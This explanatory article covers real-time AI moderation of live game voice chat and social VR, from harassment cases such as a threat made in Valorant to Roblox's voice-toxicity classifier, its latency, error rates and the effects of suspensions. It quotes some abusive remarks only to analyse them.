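# Real-time AI moderation of live voice chat and social virtual reality

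## Why live voice and shared virtual spaces are hard to moderate

Real-time moderation means detecting abuse and acting on it while a conversation or encounter is still going on, usually within seconds. It matters most in online game voice chat, where players often talk with strangers, and in social virtual reality (social VR), where people meet, talk and move together as avatars, figures that represent users and follow the movements of their heads and hands. Companies have long relied on user reports and human moderators, many of them volunteers, to keep order. Some now use AI models to monitor live speech, and researchers are training models to detect harassment from avatars' movements.

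On 13 May 2024, Taylor Morgan, who streams games on Twitch, posted a clip from Valorant, a team shooter made by Riot Games. A teammate she did not know had asked her over the team's voice channel whether she knew what rape felt like. According to Mein-MMO's *They should never be allowed to play the game again*, she said no, he asked whether she wanted to find out, and she asked several times whether he meant that he would rape her. He replied, "You're going down the right path," as quoted by Kotaku. Then he said, "It's not rape if I like it." Morgan left the match and, Dot Esports reported, ended her broadcast. She later received a suspension for leaving, according to Inverse.

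A list of banned words would have worked poorly here because both speakers used the word "rape", and Morgan used it to find out what he meant. He phrased the threat as a question, and it became unmistakable only over several turns. A moderator would have had to track who was speaking, know that the two were strangers, and notice that he continued after she showed alarm.

*Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (Blackwell, Ellison and colleagues, 2019) recounts the experience of Jordan Belamire, who tried the VR archery game QuiVr on a friend's headset in 2016. Minutes into her first multiplayer session, a stranger approached her, rubbed her avatar's chest and groin, and continued despite her repeated requests to stop. A transcript of the session would have included her requests but not the touching. To understand the incident, a moderator would have needed to see where the stranger's hand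 was in relation to her avatar's body, how long it stayed there and whether it followed when she moved, and to connect this with what she was saying.

### How live speech and movement differ from posts

A social network can scan a post before publishing it and review it again a week later. Blackwell and colleagues point out that someone who gets abusive messages can also ask a friend to filter them, delete them unread, or go through them in bulk at a better time. None of this is possible with live voice, because listeners hear the words as the speaker says them, and a company could check them first only by delaying the conversation. Real-time moderation can therefore cut an attack short or prevent the next one, but the target has already heard the first sentence or seen the first grab.

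The second difference is that live speech leaves no record unless someone saves it. In September 2026 the FBI arrested a Fortnite player in Alabama after the game's maker, Epic Games, reported him for saying that he wanted to murder people. Some of these statements came over voice chat, and Epic handed over recordings. The man has pleaded not guilty. Carpenter (2026), in *FBI Arrests 29-Year-Old Man Making Threats In Fortnite*, presumes that Epic learned of the threats through its voice-reporting tool. Epic says that it receives audio only if voice reporting is on and a participant files a report, and the tool captures only the last five minutes. If Carpenter's presumption is right, the recordings exist because another player reported the man within five minutes of his statements.

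Other services kept less. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, did not record live voice or video calls when Olaizola Rosenblat (2023) examined it in *Gaming The System*, a report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. She concluded that spoken extremism was likely to evade Discord's detection entirely. Social VR users described a similar lack of evidence to Blackwell and colleagues. One doubted that a report would do any good, since nothing had documented the behaviour. Another could prove his case only because he was already running third-party software to share clips with friends. Recordings can also be misused. Several interviewees knew of people who secretly filmed encounters and put them on YouTube, sometimes deceptively edited, so a clip that a user submits is not proof by itself.

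Even people who witness abuse may not be able to tell who is speaking. One interviewee was at a virtual comedy show when an audience member began making racist remarks. He could hear everyone around him but could not tell which avatar the voice belonged to, so he muted the whole audience. A moderation system has the same problem if it receives only the room's mixed audio, but not if it receives a separate stream from each user.

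Meaning is also hard to judge in live settings because it depends on tone, on people's relationships to each other, and on where they are. Competitive players insult each other constantly, and many enjoy it. *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a case study of voice moderation in Call of Duty, treats telling banter from hostility as one of a detector's main tasks, and notes that a transcript loses much of the audio context that distinguishes them. After the Morgan clip spread, Anna Donlon, the head of Valorant, told players who make "truly evil statements under the guise of regular shit talk" to play something else, according to PC Gamer's *Valorant boss announces new measures to crack down on toxic players*. Her distinction separates the extreme cases but gives a classifier (a model that scores a clip of speech or movement for each kind of violation) little help with the ones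 in between.

Movement is no easier to interpret. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, observes in *Content Moderation in Multi-User Immersive Experiences* that platforms have to tell a slap or punch from a high-five or fist bump. These gestures produce similar data because each involves a hand moving quickly towards another avatar and making contact. Context also matters, since a shove that belongs in a boxing game is an assault in a virtual lounge. ITIF also doubts that softer measures will carry over from social media. A warning label on a misleading post can make readers pause, but the effect of labelling an object that people can walk around and pick up is unclear, and there is no obvious place to attach a label to a gesture.

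Whether users already know each other also matters. Blackwell and colleagues cite a small study that introduced thirteen women to social VR. In Facebook Spaces, where users met only their Facebook friends, none of the women reported harassment. In AltspaceVR, where strangers gathered round a virtual campfire, someone hit one of the women with a virtual stick, a male avatar followed another, and two were sexually harassed. Thirteen people are too few to establish a rate, but the same women used both platforms, so the setting is a more likely explanation for the difference than the women's own sensitivities.

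### What counts as harassment

Platforms mostly define harassment by listing forbidden acts. Discord's guidelines ruled out harassment, hate speech, threats, the glorification of violence and doxing (publishing someone's personal details to intimidate them). When Riot announced harsher penalties after the Morgan incident, it named hate speech, severe sexual content and threats of violence as the most severe behaviour, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valorant head details new hate speech policies*. AltspaceVR, a Microsoft platform that closed in 2023, had standards on harassment, bullying and unwanted advances. It also required users to respect one another's personal space, a rule that a text forum wouldn't need. Its "space bubble", an early form of the personal boundary, kept other avatars at a distance.

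Olaizola Rosenblat uses a narrower term for research, hate-based harassment, which means verbal or other abuse that targets a player's actual or perceived identity. She counts stalking, coordinated mobbing, sexual harassment, credible threats of violence, doxing, and swatting (a hoax call that sends armed police to someone's home) among its severe forms. Several of these happen partly or wholly outside the game, so a voice classifier could catch a player reading out an address but not the hoax call to the police.

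Within VR, harassment takes verbal, visual and physical forms. Verbal harassment covers insults, slurs and sexual remarks made through the voice channel or private messages. Visual harassment includes showing sexual or violent images on a shared screen or drawing them in the air. Physical harassment uses the avatar's body to simulate touching or grabbing, stand too close or block someone's way. The boundaries between these forms are not fixed. In their full paper, Blackwell and colleagues class sexual gestures as physical and the throwing of objects as "environmental". *Harassment in Social VR*, a shorter version by Blackwell, Ellison and colleagues, sorts harassment by what the target hears, feels or sees, so the gestures count as visual and the thrown objects as physical. These distinctions matter for building a detector because each form shows up in different data. Speech is in the audio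 stream, and a grab is in the coordinates of heads and hands. An obscene drawing is in neither, so the system has to examine the object or the rendered scene.

### How common it is

Olaizola Rosenblat's centre commissioned the most useful survey of games. 1,128 people who play online multiplayer games completed it between 19 and 23 January 2023, with 220 to 237 in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and South Korea. About a fifth were under 18. Over the previous year, 36% had experienced severe or hate-based harassment while playing, and 51% had come across extremist statements, such as claims that violence against women is justified.

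The share of respondents who had encountered statements portraying an ethnic, gender or religious group as inferior varied widely by country, from 23% in France to 50% in South Korea, with the United States at 41%. The range was narrower for statements supporting physical violence against people because of their identity, from 25% in France and the United Kingdom to 35% in the United States. Each country had about 220 respondents, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance. The gap between France and South Korea is too large to be chance, though players in the two countries may also differ in what they play and in what they consider a claim of inferiority.

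None of these figures covers voice chat separately. Speechly, a company that sold speech technology, asked about it in a survey published in March 2023, and 49.4% of the players surveyed said they had experienced toxic incidents through voice chat. Speechly had an interest in a high number, and "toxic" covers far more than the severe harassment in the NYU survey. For VR, Blackwell and colleagues cite a survey of frequent headset users in which 49% of women and 36% of men described sexual harassment, which ranged from hearing one sexually explicit comment to groping and stalking. More recent figures are scarce. In October 2025, Olaizola Rosenblat still relied on the 2023 survey and called the scale of hostile behaviour in online games understudied.

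Self-reports are good evidence that many players meet abuse, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens per match or per hour, which the designer of a detector needs to know. Suppose a woman plays 300 matches a year, and each match independently has a 1 in 670 chance of involving severe harassment. Her chance of being severely harassed at least once that year is 1 − (1 − 1/670)³⁰⁰, or about 36%. If she plays only 30 matches, a 1 in 68 chance per match gives the same 36%. An annual survey would show the same result in both cases, although harassment is about ten times as frequent per match in the second.

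Surveys also depend on people recognising what happened to them as harassment. Of the 25 VR users whom Blackwell and colleagues interviewed, 18 described treatment that the researchers would class as harassment, yet very few said yes when asked directly whether anyone had ever harassed them. One explained that he was so used to it from online games that he hardly noticed it. A survey that asks only about "harassment" will probably undercount it, while one that lists specific behaviours will include some incidents that respondents considered unimportant. Players' reports to the companies are not a reliable measure either, since Olaizola Rosenblat found low rates of reporting in many games alongside high rates of harassment. The companies' own data could show how common harassment is, but in 2023 most companies were unwilling to share it with researchers.

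### What VR users mean by harassment

Blackwell and colleagues worked for Oculus, the headset maker that Facebook owned, and held their interviews by telephone in August 2018. They chose interviewees from the 91 of 422 eligible volunteers who had already said that something in social VR had made them uncomfortable. The study is therefore valuable for the reasoning it recorded, but its 18 in 25 figure does not measure prevalence. All the interviewees lived in the United States, and 23 of the 25 were men, despite a second round of recruitment meant to find more women.

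The interviewees defined harassment in personal ways. Many used a rule of thumb that few platforms write down, which is that behavior becomes harassment if the person continues after you have asked them to stop. Under that rule, the same act can be innocent the first time and abusive the third, so a classifier that scores each clip alone cannot apply it. One man rated remarks on his own scale, giving a joke about somebody's mother a zero and "disgusting stuff" an eight, and he blocked people at about seven. The researchers note that the joke he rated zero might badly hurt a listener whose mother had just died.

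Embodiment, the sense that the avatar's body is one's own, made the experience worse for many of the interviewees. One said that a crowd pressing round his avatar made him anxious even though he knew it was virtual. But one of the two women said that unwanted touching in VR would bother her much less than physical touching and would not be a big deal. Others thought that people behave better when facing a human-looking figure than they do in text. The same recorded movement can therefore be a serious violation for one user and a nuisance for another. A moderation system can't tell which from the hand's coordinates alone, but it may be able to if it also considers the target's reaction.

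Avatars hide much of a user's identity, but voice reveals gender and accent, and height often reveals age because the headset tracks its distance from the floor. Interviewees thought that women, children, people of colour and people with foreign accents received more abuse because of this. One Black man used a white avatar in social VR to avoid racist treatment.

Norms were unsettled among the interviewees. Most knew that codes of conduct existed but could not recall a single rule from them. They relied on what they called common sense, which differed from person to person. One praised VRChat, a large social platform, by comparing it to the Wild West. Another, who moderated events in AltspaceVR, used to talk to offenders privately and found that almost all of them had not understood the rules. Several interviewees wanted newcomers to get a second or third chance. An automatic system that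 treats new users and habitual abusers alike would go against what these interviewees thought was fair.

Later studies interviewed people this sample mostly missed. *Towards Leveraging AI-based Moderation to Address Emergent Harassment in Social Virtual Reality* (2023) draws on interviews with 39 users of diverse backgrounds. Related projects interviewed 31 women and, separately, 30 users, with particular attention to women, LGBTQ people and ethnic minorities. The study of 30 users named abuse done through the avatar's body "embodied harassment". Voice chat is much older than social VR, but its norms are not settled either. In autumn 2026, the makers of the shooter Marvel Rivals were still telling players that they would not accept toxic remarks "simply because they are unfortunately common", according to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals addresses the game's toxic speech problem*.

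### From capture to appeal

Any moderation system, whether volunteers or a speech model, has to complete five steps: capture, detection, decision, intervention and appeal.

Capture means obtaining the evidence, which may be audio, avatar positions or the scene itself, and identifying who produced it. The comedy-show heckler escaped because this step failed. Detection means noticing that something in the evidence may break the rules. A classifier does this by scoring each clip and flagging those that score above a set threshold. A flag is only a suspicion. In the decision step, a person or a fixed rule determines whether a violation took place and, if so, what response fits it.

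The response, or intervention, can be a warning, a mute, the separation of two avatars, removal from the room or a ban. After the Morgan incident, Riot said it would expand Voice Evaluation, its automated monitoring of voice chat, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *No one should have to "grow a thicker skin"* reported. Riot also said it would ban the hardware of the worst offenders so that they could not simply open new accounts. The first measure strengthens detection and the second strengthens intervention. Kotaku Australia quoted Donlon as conceding that Riot's systems "can't catch everything". The final step, appeal, lets a penalized person contest the decision. It depends on the first step, because if nobody kept the audio, the reviewer has only the system's verdict to go by.

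The steps do not always come in this order. In a fictional example that Olaizola Rosenblat uses to explain the system in Call of Duty, the software restricts a suspect's chat at once and sends a recording and transcript to a human moderator, who then decides. This shortens the latency, the time between an act and the system's response, but it also means that some people's chat is restricted for a while before anyone has judged them.

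Published statistics rarely let outsiders follow a case from start to finish. Discord disclosed that in early 2022 it acted on 9% of user reports of harassment or bullying and 74% of reports of violent extremism. The gap could mean that users reported many harmless quarrels as harassment, or that Discord applied a stricter standard before acting on harassment reports. Discord did not disclose how long reports took to resolve.

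### Counting the errors

A detection system can miss a violation or flag something harmless, and four measures describe how often these errors happen. For example, a hypothetical system checks 10,000 clips of speech, 100 of which contain a violation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip contains a violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clip is harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

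The base rate is the share of all clips that contain a violation, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that the system wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged clips that contain a violation, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless clips, because harmless clips outnumber violating ones 99 to 1.

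Precision and the false positive rate both deal with false alarms, and companies' announcements can make them easy to confuse. The false positive rate is how often the system flags innocent remarks, which matters to players. Moderators reviewing a queue of flags need the precision, which is the share of those flags that are correct. Raising the threshold usually improves both but lowers recall, because the system flags fewer doubtful cases, some of which are real violations.

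All four numbers also depend on which 100 clips people put in the top row. They decide by listening to the clips and applying the rules. If they disagree about banter as much as Blackwell and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about harassment, two teams can score the same system on the same clips and get different precision and recall.

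## Roblox's voice classifier and the limits of speed

Roblox is a platform where users, many of them children and teenagers, build games and play games built by others. When the company began work on live voice, it had almost no labelled clips, which it needed to train a classifier and count its errors. Roblox says its users talked for an average of 1.1 million hours a day in early 2025, in 28 languages. Listening to all of it once would take 137,500 people working an eight-hour shift every day.

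### Training on labels made by machine

Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* estimates that the company needed thousands of hours of labelled speech for each language, which people would have taken years to label. Roblox already had a filter for typed chat, so its engineers used a five-step process to turn speech into text and have the filter label it.

1. They split each recording wherever the speaker paused. Roblox's own researchers Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, used a feature of the Opus audio format for this. Opus largely stops sending data when nobody is talking, so the pauses are easy to find.
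2. An open-source speech recogniser transcribed the pieces.
3. The text filter labelled each transcript. It combines DistilBERT, a compact language model, with fixed rules that match particular strings of letters, and it had learned from typed messages that people had labelled. The labels were profanity, bullying, discrimination, dating and "other", which covered subjects such as drugs and self-harm that came up too rarely to have their own category.
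4. The engineers trained a new model on the raw audio and these labels, without the transcripts. One clip can break several rules, so the model gives a separate score for each category.
5. They tested the model on clips that people had labelled. Roblox's moderators were already classifying voice clips from abuse reports, which produced too few labels for training but enough for a test.

Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on 4,080 hours of machine-labelled English speech and tested it on 493 hours labelled by people. Several people labelled each test clip to reduce mistakes.

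The engineers found that training tolerated a fair number of errors in the machine labels. This is plausible for random errors, such as an occasional misheard word, because they don't push the model in a consistent direction. Systematic errors are harder to overcome. A text filter gives a joke and a threat the same label if the words are the same, so those labels alone don't teach a model to use tone of voice, even though its input contains it. When Roblox released the second version of its model in 2025, it similarly wrote that labels from transcripts "can't fully capture the nuances" of voice chat, and it added a final round of training on human labels.

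Liu and colleagues tried another way to get more out of the transcripts. A text encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. During training, they rewarded the speech model both for predicting the right labels and for producing numbers close to the text encoder's numbers for the same clip. The quantity they minimised was

L = α · L(classifier) + (1 − α) · L(text),

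where L(classifier) measures wrong labels, L(text) measures the mismatch with the text encoder, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 1 the training is the ordinary kind. The best result came at α = 0.1, which put nine-tenths of the weight on matching the meaning of the sentence. Average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, rose from 66 to 77 (out of 100) for racist speech but only from 94 to 95 for profanity. Profanity had little room to improve, since a model can learn a few dozen swear words by their sound. The text encoder is necessary only during training, so the finished classifier still works from audio alone.

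### Why the live system skips transcription

Roblox's engineers decided against running the labelling pipeline on live conversations because transcribing everything would have been too slow and too expensive. The pipeline's speech recogniser writes its transcript one fragment at a time and has to rerun part of its network for each one, while a classifier processes the clip once and returns a handful of scores.

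The engineers also had to choose how much audio to give the classifier at a time, since a short window cuts sentences in half and a long one delays the result. They measured utterances over several days of voice chat, found that 75% lasted less than 15 seconds, and set the window at 15 seconds. In their tests, Liu and colleagues divided longer clips into 15-second pieces and gave each clip the highest score among its pieces. They excluded clips shorter than a second from the training data because these held too little meaning to judge.

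Fifteen seconds is long enough to capture most sentences, but most arguments last longer. In the Valorant exchange, a classifier that scores each of a speaker's utterances separately would have received the question from Taylor Morgan's teammate, his reply and his final remark each without the others. The final remark was explicit enough to flag by itself, but "You're going down the right path" was not.

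The engineers tried three designs to make the model fast. The first was WavLM, an open speech model, fine-tuned on Roblox's machine-labelled speech. It gave good results but ran too slowly. The second was a version with fewer layers, trained from scratch. The third used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher". A teacher's score of 0.6 for bullying is more informative than a yes-or-no label because it shows that the clip is borderline. The teacher was the part of the Whisper speech recogniser that processes sound, and the student was the compact version of WavLM.

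| Model (2024) | Training audio | Parameters | Inference per second of audio | Inference for a 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned WavLM | 2,300 hours | 96 million | 102 ms | 1.53 s |
| Trained from scratch | 7,071 hours | 52 million | 83 ms | 1.25 s |
| Distilled | 4,080 hours | 48 million | 50 ms | 0.75 s |

The last column is the inference time multiplied by 15. Distillation can reduce accuracy. In *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language*, Abu Nada, Latif and Qadir (2023) distilled a different speech model, which became 3.7 times smaller and twice as fast, but its accuracy fell by 8%. Roblox's engineers say their distilled model was about as accurate as the fine-tuned one, though they do not give side-by-side figures.

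Roblox also made the model over 25% faster by storing some of its numbers less precisely, and got a speedup of more than 40% by changing how it first processes sound. A separate detector for human speech cut the amount of audio to classify by about 10% and kept noisy microphones from confusing the classifier.

These savings matter more for cost than for response time. At 1.1 million hours of speech a day, about 46,000 hours of audio arrive every hour. At 102 ms of processing per second of audio, Roblox would need about 4,700 copies of the model running continuously, and at 50 ms about 2,300. The same improvement brings the response to an insult forward by at most 0.78 seconds.

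### The latency of one insult

Suppose one player says an insulting sentence that lasts three seconds, and another opens a 15-second rant with an insult. The table below times both from the first word. The inference times come from Roblox's distilled model. The other processing times are assumptions, since Roblox has not published them, and they exclude queueing at busy times.

| Step | Three-second insult | Insult at the start of a 15-second rant |
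|---|---|---|
| Speaker finishes, or the window fills | 3.00 s | 15.00 s |
| Pause that marks the end of the utterance (assumed) | 0.50 s | none |
| Inference | 0.15 s | 0.75 s |
| Choice of penalty (assumed) | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Notice reaches the speaker's screen (assumed) | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total from the first word | 3.95 s | 16.05 s |

Nearly all of this time is spent waiting for the speaker. An instant classifier would save 0.15 seconds on the short insult and 0.75 seconds on the rant. Roblox says its classifier moderates voice within 15 seconds, but doesn't say whether that is measured from the first word or from the end of the clip. If it is measured from the first word, the rant would miss the target by a second.

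Roblox could shorten the wait by scoring the latest 15 seconds of speech every second, but the notice would still arrive after the insult. Roblox would also have to process each second of audio up to 15 times, and early scores would be based on unfinished sentences.

The alternative is to hold speech back until the classifier has scored it, but the delay would disrupt conversation. The standard guidance on delay comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. According to its *One-way transmission time* (2003), most uses are essentially unaffected if sound takes less than 150 ms to travel from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear, although some highly interactive tasks can suffer even below 100 ms. Network planners should not exceed 400 ms. The ITU's curve relating delay to callers' likely satisfaction assumes no echo and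 no loss of quality from compression, so real calls will tend to do worse. The guidance is old and deals mainly with telephone calls, but the ITU still lists it as in force, and teammates warning each other about an enemy probably tolerate less delay than people on the phone.

To block the three-second insult, Roblox would have to delay the audio by 3.75 seconds, which is the total in the table without the final notice and 25 times the 150 ms figure. It would have to delay everyone's audio, because it can't know in advance which sentences will be abusive. A player who asked a question would wait at least 7.5 seconds for the answer, since the question and the reply would each arrive 3.75 seconds late.

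Typed chat does not have this problem because a message is complete before the user sends it. Roblox's text filter blocks forbidden terms within milliseconds. Since March 2026 it has also rephrased profanity instead of covering it with hash signs, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" (Roblox, 2026). Roblox tells parents, "Voice conversations are not filtered." The company monitors them and sends the speaker notices. Its help page *How can I stay safe while using voice chat?* advises listeners to mute the speaker and report the abuse.

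### Bleeping single words

Bleeping a word requires less delay than judging a sentence, because the system doesn't have to wait for the speaker to finish. The system needs a speech recogniser that works while the person is talking, the exact start and end of each word, and a buffer that holds the audio until the recogniser has identified the word. The buffer has to be at least as long as the word plus the recogniser's delay, or the start of the word will get through.

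Streaming recognisers improved a great deal in 2026. In February, the French company Mistral released a model, described in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), with a delay that users can set in steps of 80 ms. With a delay of 480 ms, it got 8.5% of words wrong on short English recordings, almost the same as Whisper, which processed the complete recordings. At 240 ms, the error rate was 10%. The model has 4.4 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as Roblox's distilled classifier, so running it on every conversation would cost far more.

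The delay setting also understates the real wait. Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, measured how long the Mistral model took to commit to each word after the word ended, and averaged these delays over each utterance. The median utterance had an average delay of 0.77 seconds at the 80 ms setting and 1.17 seconds at 480 ms. Retraining the model with a reward for committing early reduced these medians only to 0.74 and 1.04 seconds, although it also reduced errors at both settings. At the faster setting, the slowest 5% of utterances still had average delays of about 0.95 seconds or more. If a swear word lasts 0.4 seconds and the recogniser takes a typical 0.74 seconds to commit to it, the buffer must hold 1.14 seconds of speech, nearly three times the ITU's planning limit. Words that take longer to recognise would need a longer buffer, and computing and network time would add to the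 delay.

A detector that listens only for certain words could be faster than a full recogniser and still catch many offences. At the 2025 Game Developers Conference, Roblox's Kiran Bhat said that a list of 50 keywords captures the "vast majority" of offences, according to PC Gamer's *'Humans still surpass machines'*. Roblox's engineers have been exploring how to detect selected keywords without transcription, though they want them for better labels and for explaining penalties to users. Even a perfect keyword detector would need to hear most of a word to distinguish it from others that begin the same way, and a 0.4-second word uses up the ITU's 400 ms before the audio is sent. Such a detector would also have bleeped Taylor Morgan's questions along with her teammate's threat.

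Bleeping works well when nobody needs to reply, because the audio can be delayed. Broadcasters traditionally delayed "live" programmes by seven seconds so that an editor could cut swear words, according to Trend Hunter's *Censoring in Real-Time*, which also reports that Microsoft sought a patent in 2004 for doing this automatically, including in game chat. LiveVoice, which provides live translation for events, now offers automatic bleeping. According to its *Profanity filter*, the bleeping applies to the AI-generated voice that reads out the translation, which already lags behind the speaker.

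The best-known attempt to bring it to game chat was Intel's Bleep. Intel showed a prototype in 2019 and later announced a beta, according to PC Gamer's *Intel will launch its anti-toxicity voice chat AI in beta*. The software ran on the listener's own Windows PC and worked with many chat programs. *Haters Gonna Mute* lists nine categories of abuse, such as misogyny and sexually explicit language. For each category, listeners could filter out none, some, most or all of the offending speech, and a separate on-off switch covered one racial slur. These settings suit users who disagree about banter, but the filtering still required a delay. It is unclear whether Intel ever released a finished version.

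No major voice chat platform appears to bleep out individual words in live conversation. Platforms that mute automatically mute the speaker after the offence. In its *State of Voice Moderation*, Rec Room, a social game popular in VR, described giving players a friendly warning for a single lapse, then muting them for increasingly long periods. These mutes need no audio buffer because they are meant to prevent the next insult.

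### Growth to June 2026

Roblox first used its classifier on abuse reports. In January 2024, engineering manager Andrew Portner said in Roblox's *Inside the Tech* that within a few months of launch the model was handling almost all reports of voice abuse in English. Roblox had also just started sending automatic notices to speakers, which meant running the classifier on all voice chat, not only reported clips. Later that year, Roblox published a version of the model for others to use.

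The second public version, in April 2025, covered eight languages. According to Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model*, its engineers trained it on more than 100,000 hours of machine-labelled speech, deliberately including a larger share of abusive clips than ordinary chat contains, and then fine-tuned it on human labels. The model grew from 94.6 million to 120.2 million parameters but needed 20% to 30% less computing time for clips of 4 to 15 seconds. An extra layer near the input compresses the sound into a shorter sequence, so the most compute-intensive layers process fewer steps.

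Changes in Roblox's rules can make old labels wrong. If the company starts to allow a phrase that it used to forbid, the model will learn the old rule from thousands of hours of training data. So the engineers gave the model a separate output for the old policy. The old data could then still improve the shared part of the network, which learns to interpret speech, without affecting the scores that Roblox uses for its current rules.

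By June 2026 Roblox's internal system had 320 million parameters, covered 30 languages and handled 10,000 requests a second at peak, up from 2,000 in 2024. Roblox trained the latest public version on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people, according to *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). People therefore labelled about a tenth of the training data, although Roblox had once thought it impractical to label a few thousand hours by hand. The system now has eight categories instead of five, which the public model's documentation lists as: asking for personal information, discrimination, harassment, sexual content, illegal and regulated content, dating and romance, profanity, and disruptive audio.

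Roblox still distils the public model from a larger teacher model and still intends it for clips of up to 15 seconds, warning that accuracy may fall on longer ones. Over two years, Roblox has added languages and categories and, by its own measure, improved recall, but the latency still includes the wait for the speaker to finish.

### From flag to penalty

The classifier only produces scores. A second system, which Roblox calls the consequence model, uses them to choose an intervention. It starts with a warning on the speaker's screen and moves to stronger measures if the behaviour continues. Portner said Roblox looks at patterns over time before it acts, and that its policies depend on the speaker's age and whether the conversation is public or private. The company has not published the model's rules, so outsiders do not know how many flags lead to a penalty or how quickly old flags expire.

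Keeping a history of a speaker's flags makes up for some of the classifier's weaknesses. Even if a single flag has a fair chance of being wrong, five flags in an evening are much less likely to all be wrong, provided that the errors are independent. They may not be, because a speaker whose accent or favourite slang confuses the classifier will trigger the same mistake repeatedly, and the consequence model could treat this as persistent abuse.

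The warning names the policy that the speaker appears to have broken and offers a chance to appeal. People handle the appeals, and Roblox's voice recordings can serve as evidence. Roblox may record voice anywhere on the platform, and it deletes the recordings after seven days if nobody reports a violation and its systems detect none. Users cannot opt out of recording and still use voice chat.

If the speaker continues, the penalties increase, up to the loss of voice chat. In February 2026 Roblox widened the range of timeouts for typed chat. Small but repeated violations used to bring a timeout of up to 30 minutes and now bring one of five minutes to several days, according to Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026). Repeated violations in any form of communication can still lead to a ban of the whole account. Roblox says it prefers penalties limited to communication because they leave users free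 to play and to sell the things they make. These penalties also help its business, since a muted player can keep spending money.

### What changed after launch

Roblox has published several figures for the system's effect, based on very different evidence. It reports 15.3% fewer severe voice abuse reports and 11.4% fewer violations per minute of speech from the "initial rollout". Its engineers mention experiments with sending notices to users, so these figures may compare users who received notices with users who did not. But the engineers describe no control group, time period or margin of error, so the figures could also come from simply comparing the weeks before and after launch.

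A fall in both user reports and violations per minute is somewhat better evidence of improved behavior than a fall in either alone. User reports depend on whether listeners file them. The violation rate does not, but Roblox does not say how it counted violations. If it used the classifier, speakers who switched to insults that the classifier misses would appear to have improved, though listeners could still report them. The effect is also modest, with violations per minute of speech falling by about 11%.

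Abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than 50% among US users after Roblox launched the classifier and its notices. This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in the meantime. Roblox says it shipped more than 40 safety improvements in 2024 alone, including new parental controls, and any of them could have affected who used voice chat or how they behaved. Hannes Heikinheimo, who leads the company's work on voice safety, said at the 2025 conference that reports per hour of talk had halved in about a year. The system expanded to 31 countries during that year, so if his figure covers all of them, it also reflects a change in who was talking.

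If the notices cut violations by about 11%, they alone are unlikely to explain a 50% fall in reports. Repeated warnings and suspensions may have had a growing effect over the months. Listeners may also have become less inclined to report once they knew software was monitoring the conversation. Roblox's public figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

For typed chat, Roblox does attribute its figures to experiments. Notices and timeouts led to 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer penalties from abuse reports. These effects are much smaller than 50%, but typed chat already had a filter, so less abuse was getting through.

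Roblox also says that suspensions have an effect for up to three weeks. This matches by far the best evidence it has published, two randomised experiments that Gleason, Leavitt and Daly ran on the platform in July and August 2024 (*In Suspense About Suspensions?*, 2025). All three worked at Roblox, and Gleason was also at Northeastern University. The first experiment suspended 511,304 users for either one hour or one day, chosen at random, after their first violation in a month. The second suspended 262,745 users for either one day or three days after their second violation.

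After a one-hour suspension, 27% of users broke the rules again before the experiment ended. A one-day suspension reduced that share by 6.7%, or a little under two percentage points. In the second experiment, 47% reoffended after a one-day suspension, and a three-day suspension reduced that share by 8.1%. The longer penalty worked best on people with no previous violations, whose reoffending fell by 12.6%, compared with 4.4% for those with five or more. It hardly reduced the time people spent on Roblox.

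The randomisation makes these results credible, but they cover less than Roblox's summary implies. The experiments compared long suspensions with short ones rather than with no suspension, so they do not measure the full effect of suspending somebody. All the cases began with reports from other users rather than automatic flags on live speech. The violations included harassment, bullying and scamming, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, and the researchers left out the most serious ones and all users under 13. It is unclear whether a day without voice chat has the same effect as a day without Roblox.

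Twenty-one days after the suspensions began, reoffending was still 3.1% lower with the longer penalty in the first experiment and 4.6% lower in the second. These rates are cumulative, so they include offences that the longer suspension prevented by keeping people out for the first one or three days, and they don't isolate behaviour in the third week. The experiments lasted only 26 days, so the effect may have continued beyond the three weeks reported.

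Even a suspension from the whole platform did not keep everyone out. After the shorter suspensions had expired, the longer ones still running would have reduced reoffending by 100% if they had kept every suspended user out. The actual reductions were 33% and 26%, and Gleason and colleagues concluded that many suspended users had probably switched to other accounts.

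## False alarms and missed abuse in live voice

Roblox published error rates for each language when it released the third version of its open voice classifier in June 2026. For English, it set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless test clips. At that threshold, the classifier missed 32.1% of violations (67.9% recall), and 31.5% of its flags were wrong (68.5% precision).

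### What a 1% false positive rate produces

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Correct flags make up bR of all clips and false alarms make up (1 − b)F, so precision P is

P = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

Roblox did not publish the base rate of its English test clips, but the formula can be rearranged to find it:

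b / (1 − b) = P / (1 − P) × F / R = 0.685 / 0.315 × 0.01 / 0.679 ≈ 0.032.

This implies that about 3.1% of clips contain a violation. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to 41% if 1% of clips contained a violation, and to 6% if 0.1% did.

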